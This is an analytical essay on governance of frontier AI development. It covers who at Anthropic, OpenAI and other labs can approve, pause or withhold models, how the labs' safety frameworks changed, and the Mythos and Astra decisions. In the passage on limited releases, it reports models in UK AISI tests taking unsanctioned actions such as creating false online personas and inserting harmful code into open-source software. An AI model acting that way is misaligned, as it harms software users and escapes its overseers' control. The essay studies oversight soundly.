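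- A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold the other. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the remaining directors.

Public shareholders divide the other 49.9% of the votes among themselves, so the founders can outvote them even when they all agree. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders lose their share of the vote once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Responsible Scaling Policy lacks fallback rules like these.

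Neither share includes the power to decide whether a model is released. The trust can change most of the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. These powers make it possible to hold the chief executive to account, but using them may take too long to stop a release.

The arrangement protects Anthropic's leaders from investors who want faster growth, but also removes those investors as a check. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake and could give away up to 98% without losing a say over the controlling vote. That weakens the founders' motive to chase profit. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, it also strengthens the case for having someone else check them, since they would bear less of the financial cost of their mistakes.

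The trust's control of the board is less secure than four seats out of seven suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post that the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) published before the filing, lists three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders, and one empty seat that belonged to the trust. Under the company's charter at that time, the chief executive broke ties. If he wanted to release a model on the ground that rivals' models were just as dangerous, and the directors split three to three over the risk report, he could cast the deciding vote on his own report. The trust would still have to approve it separately. Loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again before the listing.

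The way the trust fills its seats creates a further conflict. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of its four seats and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report relaying TechCrunch's coverage. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, adds that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but they exempt a company whose board someone else controls. Anthropic is exempt because of the trust's power over its board, so that power allows a founder to sit on the committee that can block one of the trust's choices.

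OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to overrule their board. A formal vote on one director would give Anthropic's staff a more orderly way to use the same influence, but employees who own shares are not neutral about a director who might slow the company down.

Put side by side, the published arrangements for a release look like this:

| Part in the decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
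| Supplies evidence | Staff who write the capabilities and safeguards reports | Staff who draft the risk report |
| Challenges | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, usually with outside experts |
| Decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can veto or reverse | Board; Safety and Security Committee | Board and trust, if a risk report leans on marginal risk |
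| Stands in for the decider | Whoever the chief executive designates | No one named |
| Can replace the chief executive | Company board, which the foundation appoints | Board, most of which the trust elects |

Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee too, but the Responsible Scaling Policy gives approval power to the full board, not the committee.

### What twelve companies commit to in writing

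Other large developers published less about who decides, at least in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming any. Meta mentioned a leadership team that makes release decisions. It firmly promised to stop development if its protections failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Microsoft gave designated senior executives authority over risks and described its governance in more detail than anyone else, though it did not clearly define the job of its Chief Responsible AI Officer. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a dangerous system, and included no structured reporting of risks to its board. Between February and August 2025, it replaced "would" with "may" in several places.

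These details come from Stelling and colleagues, whose study for the nonprofit SaferAI is the most thorough comparison of such documents. They scored each of the twelve companies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A definite commitment scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". One researcher scored how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. These four areas count equally, so Anthropic's total of 34% is the average of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%.

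That was the highest total. OpenAI scored 33%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria describe an ideal that no AI company has met, so low scores were expected. But a company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Most of the companies could therefore write much better governance rules by borrowing from one another, without new research.

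| What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Named owners for risks | Microsoft 75%; nine companies at 25% or less |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | Ten companies at 50% or more |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; eight companies at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%; seven companies at 0%, including OpenAI and Meta |
| External audit | G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, 90%; Anthropic 75% |

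The high marks for go/no-go rules are surprising because, according to the same study, readers often can't tell who makes the final decision or has a veto. A company can apparently score well by describing when a model may go ahead, without making clear who could refuse. Anthropic's mark for external audit also needs a caveat, because the yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures kept risks low.

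The study's main limitation is that it graded documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score below one that makes good promises and breaks them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without the report that its framework had led people to expect. They also did not judge the quality of the processes companies promised, so a company could earn marks for hiring a lenient auditor. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

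The scores also apply only to the policy versions that were graded. Anthropic was graded on version 2.2 of its policy, and it issued five new versions between February and July 2026.

### Four things an answer must contain

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test that is harder to pass with good prose. A company that says someone can stop a dangerous model must supply four things:

1. **a named owner**, meaning a person and not a committee or a job title
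2. **a date** on which the arrangement took effect or will do so
3. **a number** that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
4. **a stop** that someone has used, or tested while an independent observer watched

A company that has never stopped anything can still pass if it admits this. Marlpit could run a test by having its head of safety order a halt without warning the engineers, while an outside observer times how long the model keeps answering. If the model takes 40 minutes to stop, Marlpit knows how long its halts take and that it needs to shorten them.

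Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. This is an example of a named person actually using the power to pause releases. But because Amodei announced the pause himself, it is weak evidence that the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust could have stopped him. Better evidence would be a release that Amodei wanted but one of them blocked.

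OpenAI can name a committee chair and cite a date, October 2025. To pass, it would also have to say how many releases the committee has examined, how many it has changed, and whether it has ever halted a release or practised doing so.

### Does naming one person create a scapegoat?

One person is seldom responsible for a complex failure. Vaughan found that the Challenger disaster grew out of years of reviews that many engineers carried out in good faith. If NASA had published the name of whoever approved the launch, the public would have had someone to blame and less reason to ask how engineers had come to accept damaged seals as normal. An AI company could likewise dismiss one executive after a disaster and change nothing else.

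Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the name is meant to keep responsibility for a decision from being lost in a committee. The rest of the decision record should show who else took part and whether anyone could still have stopped the decision. Reviewers should then judge how the person decided rather than the outcome. They would check whether the person disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against critics. Someone who made a reasonable decision that ended badly could cite the record in their defence.

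Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that this does not remove the danger, which they compare to a surgeon keeping his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. An executive who fears personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, which could mean following a checklist that everyone knows is out of date.

The map of powers offers some protection against scapegoating, because a scapegoat is usually blamed for a decision they had no power to change. Suppose Marlpit names its head of safety as the owner of a release, while the chief executive sets the launch date and the head of product controls the testing budget. The head of safety will take the blame for other people's choices. Marlpit should either give the head of safety control of the date and the budget or name the chief executive as the owner of the release. Where a board or trust really decides together, the record can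 show how each member voted.

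## Deciding whether to start, delay or stop training

While a company delays training a model, nobody can steal, misuse or accidentally release it, whereas safeguards on a finished model only reduce those risks. But the company has little evidence for deciding whether to delay, because it can't test a model before training it and has to guess its abilities from earlier models. It also loses time that its rivals may use.

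Anthropic has changed its approach to this decision more than once. In 2023 it promised to pause under certain conditions, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise. In August it carried on although it had raised its estimate of the risk, but in November it delayed a training run.

### What a pause can mean

Suppose Marlpit's managers want to commit to stopping if training becomes too dangerous. They could fix a trigger in advance: if a model passes a certain score on a test of hacking skill before inspectors have approved the security of its weights, they won't start the next run. An outsider can check whether Marlpit kept this promise, and the managers choose the score before a launch is at stake. But the test may miss important dangers, and the people who run it have a reason to find that the model scored just below the trigger. The managers could instead promise to stop whenever they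 judge the risk too high. That would cover dangers nobody thought to test for, but a rival's launch could easily sway their judgement.

They also have to decide whether the promise depends on other companies. If Marlpit stops alone, its competitors may build an equally dangerous model a few months later and take its customers. If Marlpit and its competitors each promise to stop only when the others do, none of them will stop first. Each company would also need a way to check that the others had stopped.

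The managers must then say which activity stops, because a halt to one can leave the others running:

| What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Research, post-training and all use of existing models |
| All research meant to make models more capable | Safety research, sales and use of existing models |
| Use of a new model to help build the next one | Research with older models, and safety tests on the new one |

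Outsiders can also propose triggers for a pause. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked about three incidents in which Anthropic's models had entered real organisations' systems. They asked whether the company would pause comparable training runs or deployments until METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had finished reviewing the incidents. They also complained that Anthropic had not given them information they had requested. The letter gave them no power to impose a pause.

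### The promise of 2023 and how it ended

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment seemed to have a fixed trigger and to apply whatever anyone else did.

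A footnote allowed an exception, which Williams and Freund say widened over time. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The promise now depended on what rivals did, but many people still read it as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

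On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 and dropped the promise. It committed to keeping some protections whatever its competitors do, including filters, access controls and security measures for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. More demanding measures, such as securing model weights against theft by a government, became recommendations for the whole industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong protections and could lower them if its rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

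Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. If it stopped while others continued, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave staff an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since the company might then have to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended the change in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he thought sufficient regulation was unlikely and the highest standards of security were not yet possible. He also acknowledged that moving away from an implied promise to pause was the biggest change in the new version.

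Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking its earlier explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A pause would also have been a credible warning, which might have pushed governments to act. A report in which the company admits to high risk and justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

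Williams and Freund changed their minds after comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and honoured it, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

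The argument about incentives is weaker than it looks. If a company avoids admitting that it has crossed a threshold because the admission would have burdensome consequences, it can let someone else judge. Anthropic answered that no well-established organisations existed to review its risks more broadly. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would have helped these organisations form.

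### Carrying on in August 2026

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has used its risk reports to explain why it is going ahead, instead of showing that it has met a condition for doing so. In the February report's section on AI that automates research, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) concluded in the original version of its external review that the report did not adequately support this claim.

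In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of AI progress, which is the policy's threshold for automated research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) explains that the company was less confident of this conclusion than before, because its best tests no longer measured how much its models were improving. A fixed trigger has the same weakness, since it depends on a test that still works when a model nears the threshold.

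Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest released model. Staff were using Model 2 heavily to write software, carry out agent tasks and generate training data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

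Model 2's performance on one test may explain why it mattered inside the company. Anthropic asked its models to find the causes of research problems that its staff had already solved, excluding those an earlier model could reliably solve. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could completely replace its research staff. These figures come from *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

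Keeping Model 2 inside the company prevented customers from misusing it but did not slow Anthropic's research. It may have helped Anthropic pull ahead, since competitors could not study the model or copy its outputs. An analyst told Axios that if other companies slowed down while Anthropic did not commit to pausing internally, Anthropic would probably be the first to build AI with general human-level ability.

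Anthropic briefly reviewed Model 2 before its staff used it widely. The review consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and most of the test evidence came from earlier, unfinished versions of the model. The company then started with a limited internal deployment where its controls were stronger. Mowshowitz welcomed this but argued that the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use, because that may be the most dangerous step. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

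Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its continued development outweighed the costs. It counted its safeguards, the information it publishes and its support for some safety laws among the benefits. It accepted, among the costs, that its work speeds up other developers, who copy its models' outputs, learn from its research and attract more investment when it succeeds. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic cannot be objective about this. Its conclusion is also hard to test. With the 2023 promise gone, a rise in the rating from "very low" to "low" did not oblige anyone to stop. A rise to "medium" need not either, unless someone says beforehand at which rating the costs would outweigh the benefits.

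### The delay of November 2026

The threshold that Anthropic had not met in August did not last long. In the autumn the company announced that it now met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The policy did not attach a pause to that threshold. It attached a list of work that Anthropic planned to finish by then:

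- ambitious research projects on security
- complete logs of important AI development, with AI searching them for signs of trouble
- systematic tests of its models' alignment
- internal testers who are better than outside bug hunters at getting past its safeguards

In August, Mowshowitz had judged that Anthropic was not close to completing this list. Version 3.0 described such items as goals rather than hard commitments, so unfinished work would not have forced the company to stop.

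On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing pretraining from November to January. He wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. No safety or security incident prompted the decision. If the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to work on alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were in the process of moving, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. These transfers may slow the company more than the delay itself, because they take people away from research that otherwise continues.

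Under the other new measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei called the wait an experiment, and it may grow longer. Anthropic presumably judges for itself whether a model advances the frontier. The wording also leaves open whether researchers may use the model before its training ends.

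Amodei did not say who decided to delay. He used the words "We recently decided" in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In that passage, he does not say whether the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed the delay, whether anyone objected, or whether the board or the trust approved it. Nor does he set out the higher standard or name the people who will decide in January whether Anthropic has reached it.

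The word "recently" doesn't establish whether Anthropic made the decision before or after its share sale. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the sale raised $81 billion and that the shares began trading only 11 days before the announcement. A dated decision record would answer most of these questions without revealing anything useful to a thief or a competitor.

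### How six weeks can cost two days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland, who works there, reports this figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) but thinks the true one is slightly higher.

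The difference arises because research continues while pretraining is delayed. Suppose Marlpit delays a model by 42 days, and that the model would have let its researchers do in 20 days what now takes them 21. In those 42 days, they do work with the old model that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so they end up two days behind. They can also use the idle chips for experiments, and when the run starts, it benefits from six more weeks of research.

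These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the new model would let researchers do in 10 days what now takes 14, they could have done the 42 days' work in 30, so the delay sets them back 12 days. If later training runs have to wait for the delayed one to finish with the same chips, they could slip by the full six weeks. If Marlpit also stops all its capabilities research, it loses all 42 days.

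A wait before using each new model can therefore matter more than a single longer delay, because it recurs. If every new model lets researchers do in 10 days what took 14, each 14-day wait costs four days, and four models cost 16. The AI Futures Project modelled both Anthropic's wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require at first:

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
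|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up as AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. Lifland assumed that the legal wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, an assumption he called generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

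The estimate of two to three days is for how much the delay slows progress, not how much safer it makes anyone. Anthropic's staff still get six weeks to work on security and alignment, and if they use that time well, the delay is easily worth two days of lost progress. But it gives the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare for more capable AI.

### Whether to stop alone

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last point. This promise relies on judgement, and he gives no test for when that belief would become unreasonable. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had taken a similar position in June 2026, saying it would slow or pause only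 if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who leads.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this argument with numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if a less careful company does. By stopping alone, Anthropic would lower the chance to 60%.

This calculation leaves out the possibility that others would follow. Suppose a pause that everyone joined would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping first is then the better choice if the others are more than 57% likely to join. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic will lead if it continues. If it has only an even chance of leading, continuing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, and stopping is justified if the others are at least 29% likely to join.

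None of these numbers is measured, and every company is inclined to estimate the gap between 80% and 60% in its own favour. If two companies each believe they are the careful one, both will race, and at least one of them is wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's strategy increases the pressure the company describes, because its lead is meant to draw other companies towards better safety practices but also gives them a reason to speed up. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field.

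Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. It would gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries could then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that there will be six further generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each would add up to only 12 weeks.

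Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to build advanced AI safely. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers. Today's models do show it, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in one country could not be enough. A series of modest delays across the American industry might suffice if Amodei is right about the time, but if Lifland is right, Anthropic's six-week delay will make very little difference unless it helps bring about something much larger.

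### The legal risk of slowing down together

Companies could avoid the problem of a lone pause by agreeing to slow down together. In the United States, such an agreement is legally risky. Antitrust law lets each company decide on its own to slow down, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may break the law. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

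The essay appeared on 12 September. Two days later, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that leaders of some of the other largest AI companies had joined the call. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

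The subscribers would have to show that there was an agreement, and similar public positions do not prove one. But the suit shows that a promise to pause if rivals do carries legal risk. The promise is useful only if rivals respond to it, and a plaintiff would cite a public offer and a matching response as evidence of a deal. Even a failed suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the conversations that a joint pause would require. The November delay avoids most of this risk because Anthropic announced it without making it depend on anyone else.

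### Whether the pause is real

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that the delay was more than publicity, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. A second reader answered that if the company were secretly racing ahead after its public statement, someone inside would expose it. A third pointed to the staff transfers, which are expensive if genuine.

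The possibility of a whistleblower offers some protection against an outright lie, but less against a true statement that misleads. If pretraining stopped when it would have stopped anyway, the announcement could be entirely accurate, and few employees would see anything to report. To rule this out, an outsider would need to see plans from before the decision that showed a start date in November.

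In September Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has since begun working with some. An evaluator with access to the records of its computer clusters could confirm that no pretraining run began before January. Checking whether Anthropic had reached its higher standard would be harder, because the evaluator would need to know what the standard was in November, before anyone knew how much progress the company would make.

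## Deciding whether to release, restrict or withhold a model

A developer knows more when it decides whether to release a model than when it decided to train it, because it can now test the model. But the effects of a release are harder to reverse. Once outsiders have used the model, the developer can cut off their access but can't take back what they learned or built with it.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

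Releasing a model involves deciding both what people can do with it and which people can do it. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, point out that a company can give different groups different kinds of access at the same time. It might give a government tester the weights, let trusted researchers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), and offer the public only a chat window.

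| Option | Who can use the model | What the company can still undo | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment only | Staff and the company's own agents | It can switch the model off or take away its tools | Damage the model has already done, inside or outside the company |
| Chosen partners | A few organisations under contract | It can end a partner's access | What partners have learned, including any flaws they found in other people's software |
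| Staged access | Growing groups, or everyone, with some abilities reserved for vetted users | It can stop before the next stage or go back one | Whatever earlier groups did |
| General hosted release | Anyone who signs up | It can tighten filters, close accounts or withdraw the model | Attacks already made, and answers that rivals have collected to train their own models |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone | Nothing that affects existing copies | The release itself |

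How much a company can undo also depends on what the model is good at. If a hosted model writes a working attack on a web browser, the attacker keeps it even if the company closes the account later that day.

Limiting access to a few partners lowers the risk of misuse, but the model itself may still misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Among other things, the models tried to set up false personas online and to slip harmful code into open-source software. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had initially offered only to selected partners, accounted for the majority of the 19.

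A developer who makes a model's weights downloadable has to build in any protection before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this method worked for open-weight models of proteins but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, so someone who downloads such a model may be able to restore what the developer left out.

Too little access also causes harm. Kembery and Reed list delays to safety research, useful applications that never get built, and a few companies gaining too much say over advanced AI. They suggest that when the evidence is unclear, companies run the model for a sustained period behind a secure, closely monitored interface. They also want companies to commit in advance to the conditions for widening or withdrawing access. Withdrawal hurts people who have come to rely on a model, so it is fairer to tell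 them the conditions before they start relying on it.

### The steps of the decision

Companies often describe a release as a go/no-go decision. In practice they have to settle several things in turn:

1. Staff and outsiders gather evidence about what the model can do. They should include a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer.
2. Someone makes a threshold finding, a judgement about whether the results put the model over a capability threshold.
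3. Testers attack the safeguards that the company plans to use.
4. Someone estimates the residual risk, including who would suffer from it.
5. The person who holds the decision right signs off on a release to a particular group of users, or refuses.
6. The decision record sets conditions: what users may do, what the company will watch for, and which findings would make it narrow or withdraw access.

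Whether a model has crossed a threshold doesn't by itself determine whether a company should release it. A company may reasonably release a model that has crossed a threshold if its safeguards are good enough. It may also have good reason to withhold a model, as Anthropic did in April 2026, even when its safety framework doesn't require it to.

### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model and its tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. It was the company's first system card for a model it was not making generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision against general release largely to the model's hacking ability. Without human help, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers.

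Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands" of flaws. The company's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that the new model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In tests, Mythos Preview reproduced flaws and wrote a demonstration attack on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases.

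The last well-known case of a developer withholding a model from the public was OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI acted out of general caution about a model that proved harmless, whereas Anthropic had found a specific danger.

Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, according to a footnote in the system card. Under the framework, Anthropic assessed risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in these areas, though it rated the risk from misalignment higher than for earlier models. It admitted that this involved judgement calls. Many of the most objective tests were no longer very informative because the model did so well on them, so Anthropic relied more on trends and on reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently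 subjective".

The Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on how the model changed Anthropic's earlier risk analysis. Limiting access was a separate decision, which the card's section on the release decision attributes only to "we". Anthropic used its discretion cautiously, but the same policy would have allowed it to release the model to everyone.

Anthropic may also have given up less than it seems. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, and that it chose the limited launch after "overwhelmingly clear" feedback from a smaller group of testers. Withholding a model it had been about to sell would be stronger evidence of restraint.

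Anthropic's staff had by then been using an early version for six weeks, since 24 February. For the first time, the company had held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, because it feared the model might damage its internal systems. It allowed internal use on the basis of that review, and drew on weeks of further testing and use when deciding about access for outsiders.

### Who received access, and who chose them

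More than 40 organisations received access to find and repair flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Axios reported that eleven of them joined an initiative called Project Glasswing. They were three large cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), Apple, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Its terms limited the partners to cybersecurity work.

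One complaint about Glasswing is that a private company, Anthropic, alone decided who could prepare for a new kind of attack and who could have a tool capable of carrying one out. All eleven named participants are headquartered in the United States. A hospital network or another country's cybersecurity agency might have had an equally good claim to early access. A bank in the programme could also repair its systems before its competitors knew what was wrong with theirs.

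Anthropic briefed US government agencies on the model, and its choice is defensible. When the makers of Linux or a web browser fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, wherever they live. Speed also mattered, because Graham expected other companies to release similar models within six to 18 months, and governments could have spent much of that time agreeing on criteria.

A simple principle such as "defenders first" would not have settled who should get access either, because someone would still have to decide who counts as a defender. If governments qualify, someone must decide which ones, and what happens if a friendly government becomes authoritarian. A public body would have more legitimacy to answer these political questions, though it would find them just as hard.

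Anthropic could have kept the choice and made itself more answerable for it by publishing its criteria for access and giving written reasons to anyone it refused. This would not have delayed Glasswing by much. Kembery and Reed had already complained in 2024 that developers made access decisions in an ad hoc and opaque way. OpenAI's framework, for instance, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who could be trusted.

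Anthropic later offered its next generation as two models, giving Mythos 5 to selected partners first and selling Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

### What OpenAI meant by "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's framework, unlike Anthropic's, had a threshold for hacking. It rated a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if the model could, without human help, find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them. A model also qualified if it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

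On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) does not claim that Astra was Critical, but the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

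Some invented numbers help to explain why a company might act before it is sure. Suppose 20% of models like Astra are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and correctly clears 95% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Test flags the model | Test clears the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Safe | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

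The test clears 800 models, of which 40 are dangerous. A cleared model is therefore still dangerous 5% of the time.

Someone has to decide whether 5% is low enough to count as "ruled out", because the test result doesn't settle that. If Marlpit wants the figure down to 1%, its test has to catch about 96% of the dangerous models. It could instead add a second test as good as the first, which would leave eight dangerous models among 730 cleared ones, but only if the two tests make independent mistakes. If the same trick defeats both tests, the figure stays at 5%.

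The starting figure of 20% is also a guess, because there aren't 1,000 models like Astra to check. If half of such models are dangerous, one that passes the same test still has a 17% chance of being dangerous.

A named person should accept in writing that 5% of cleared models will be dangerous, and explain why that is tolerable. That is 19 safe models for each dangerous one, so releasing them all makes sense only if a dangerous release does less than 19 times as much harm as needlessly holding back a safe model. An advertising tool could easily pass that test, but a model that can break into hospital computer systems may not. A company that counts only its own losses will release too readily, because other people bear most of the harm.

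### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI slowed down while it collected more evidence. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI took these measures partly in response to the breach at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

OpenAI's monitoring system now alerts staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

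Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the slowdown a good sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, she argued that companies should take enough time to reach a reasonable standard of safety, rather than delay for a fixed period. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework that set that standard, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

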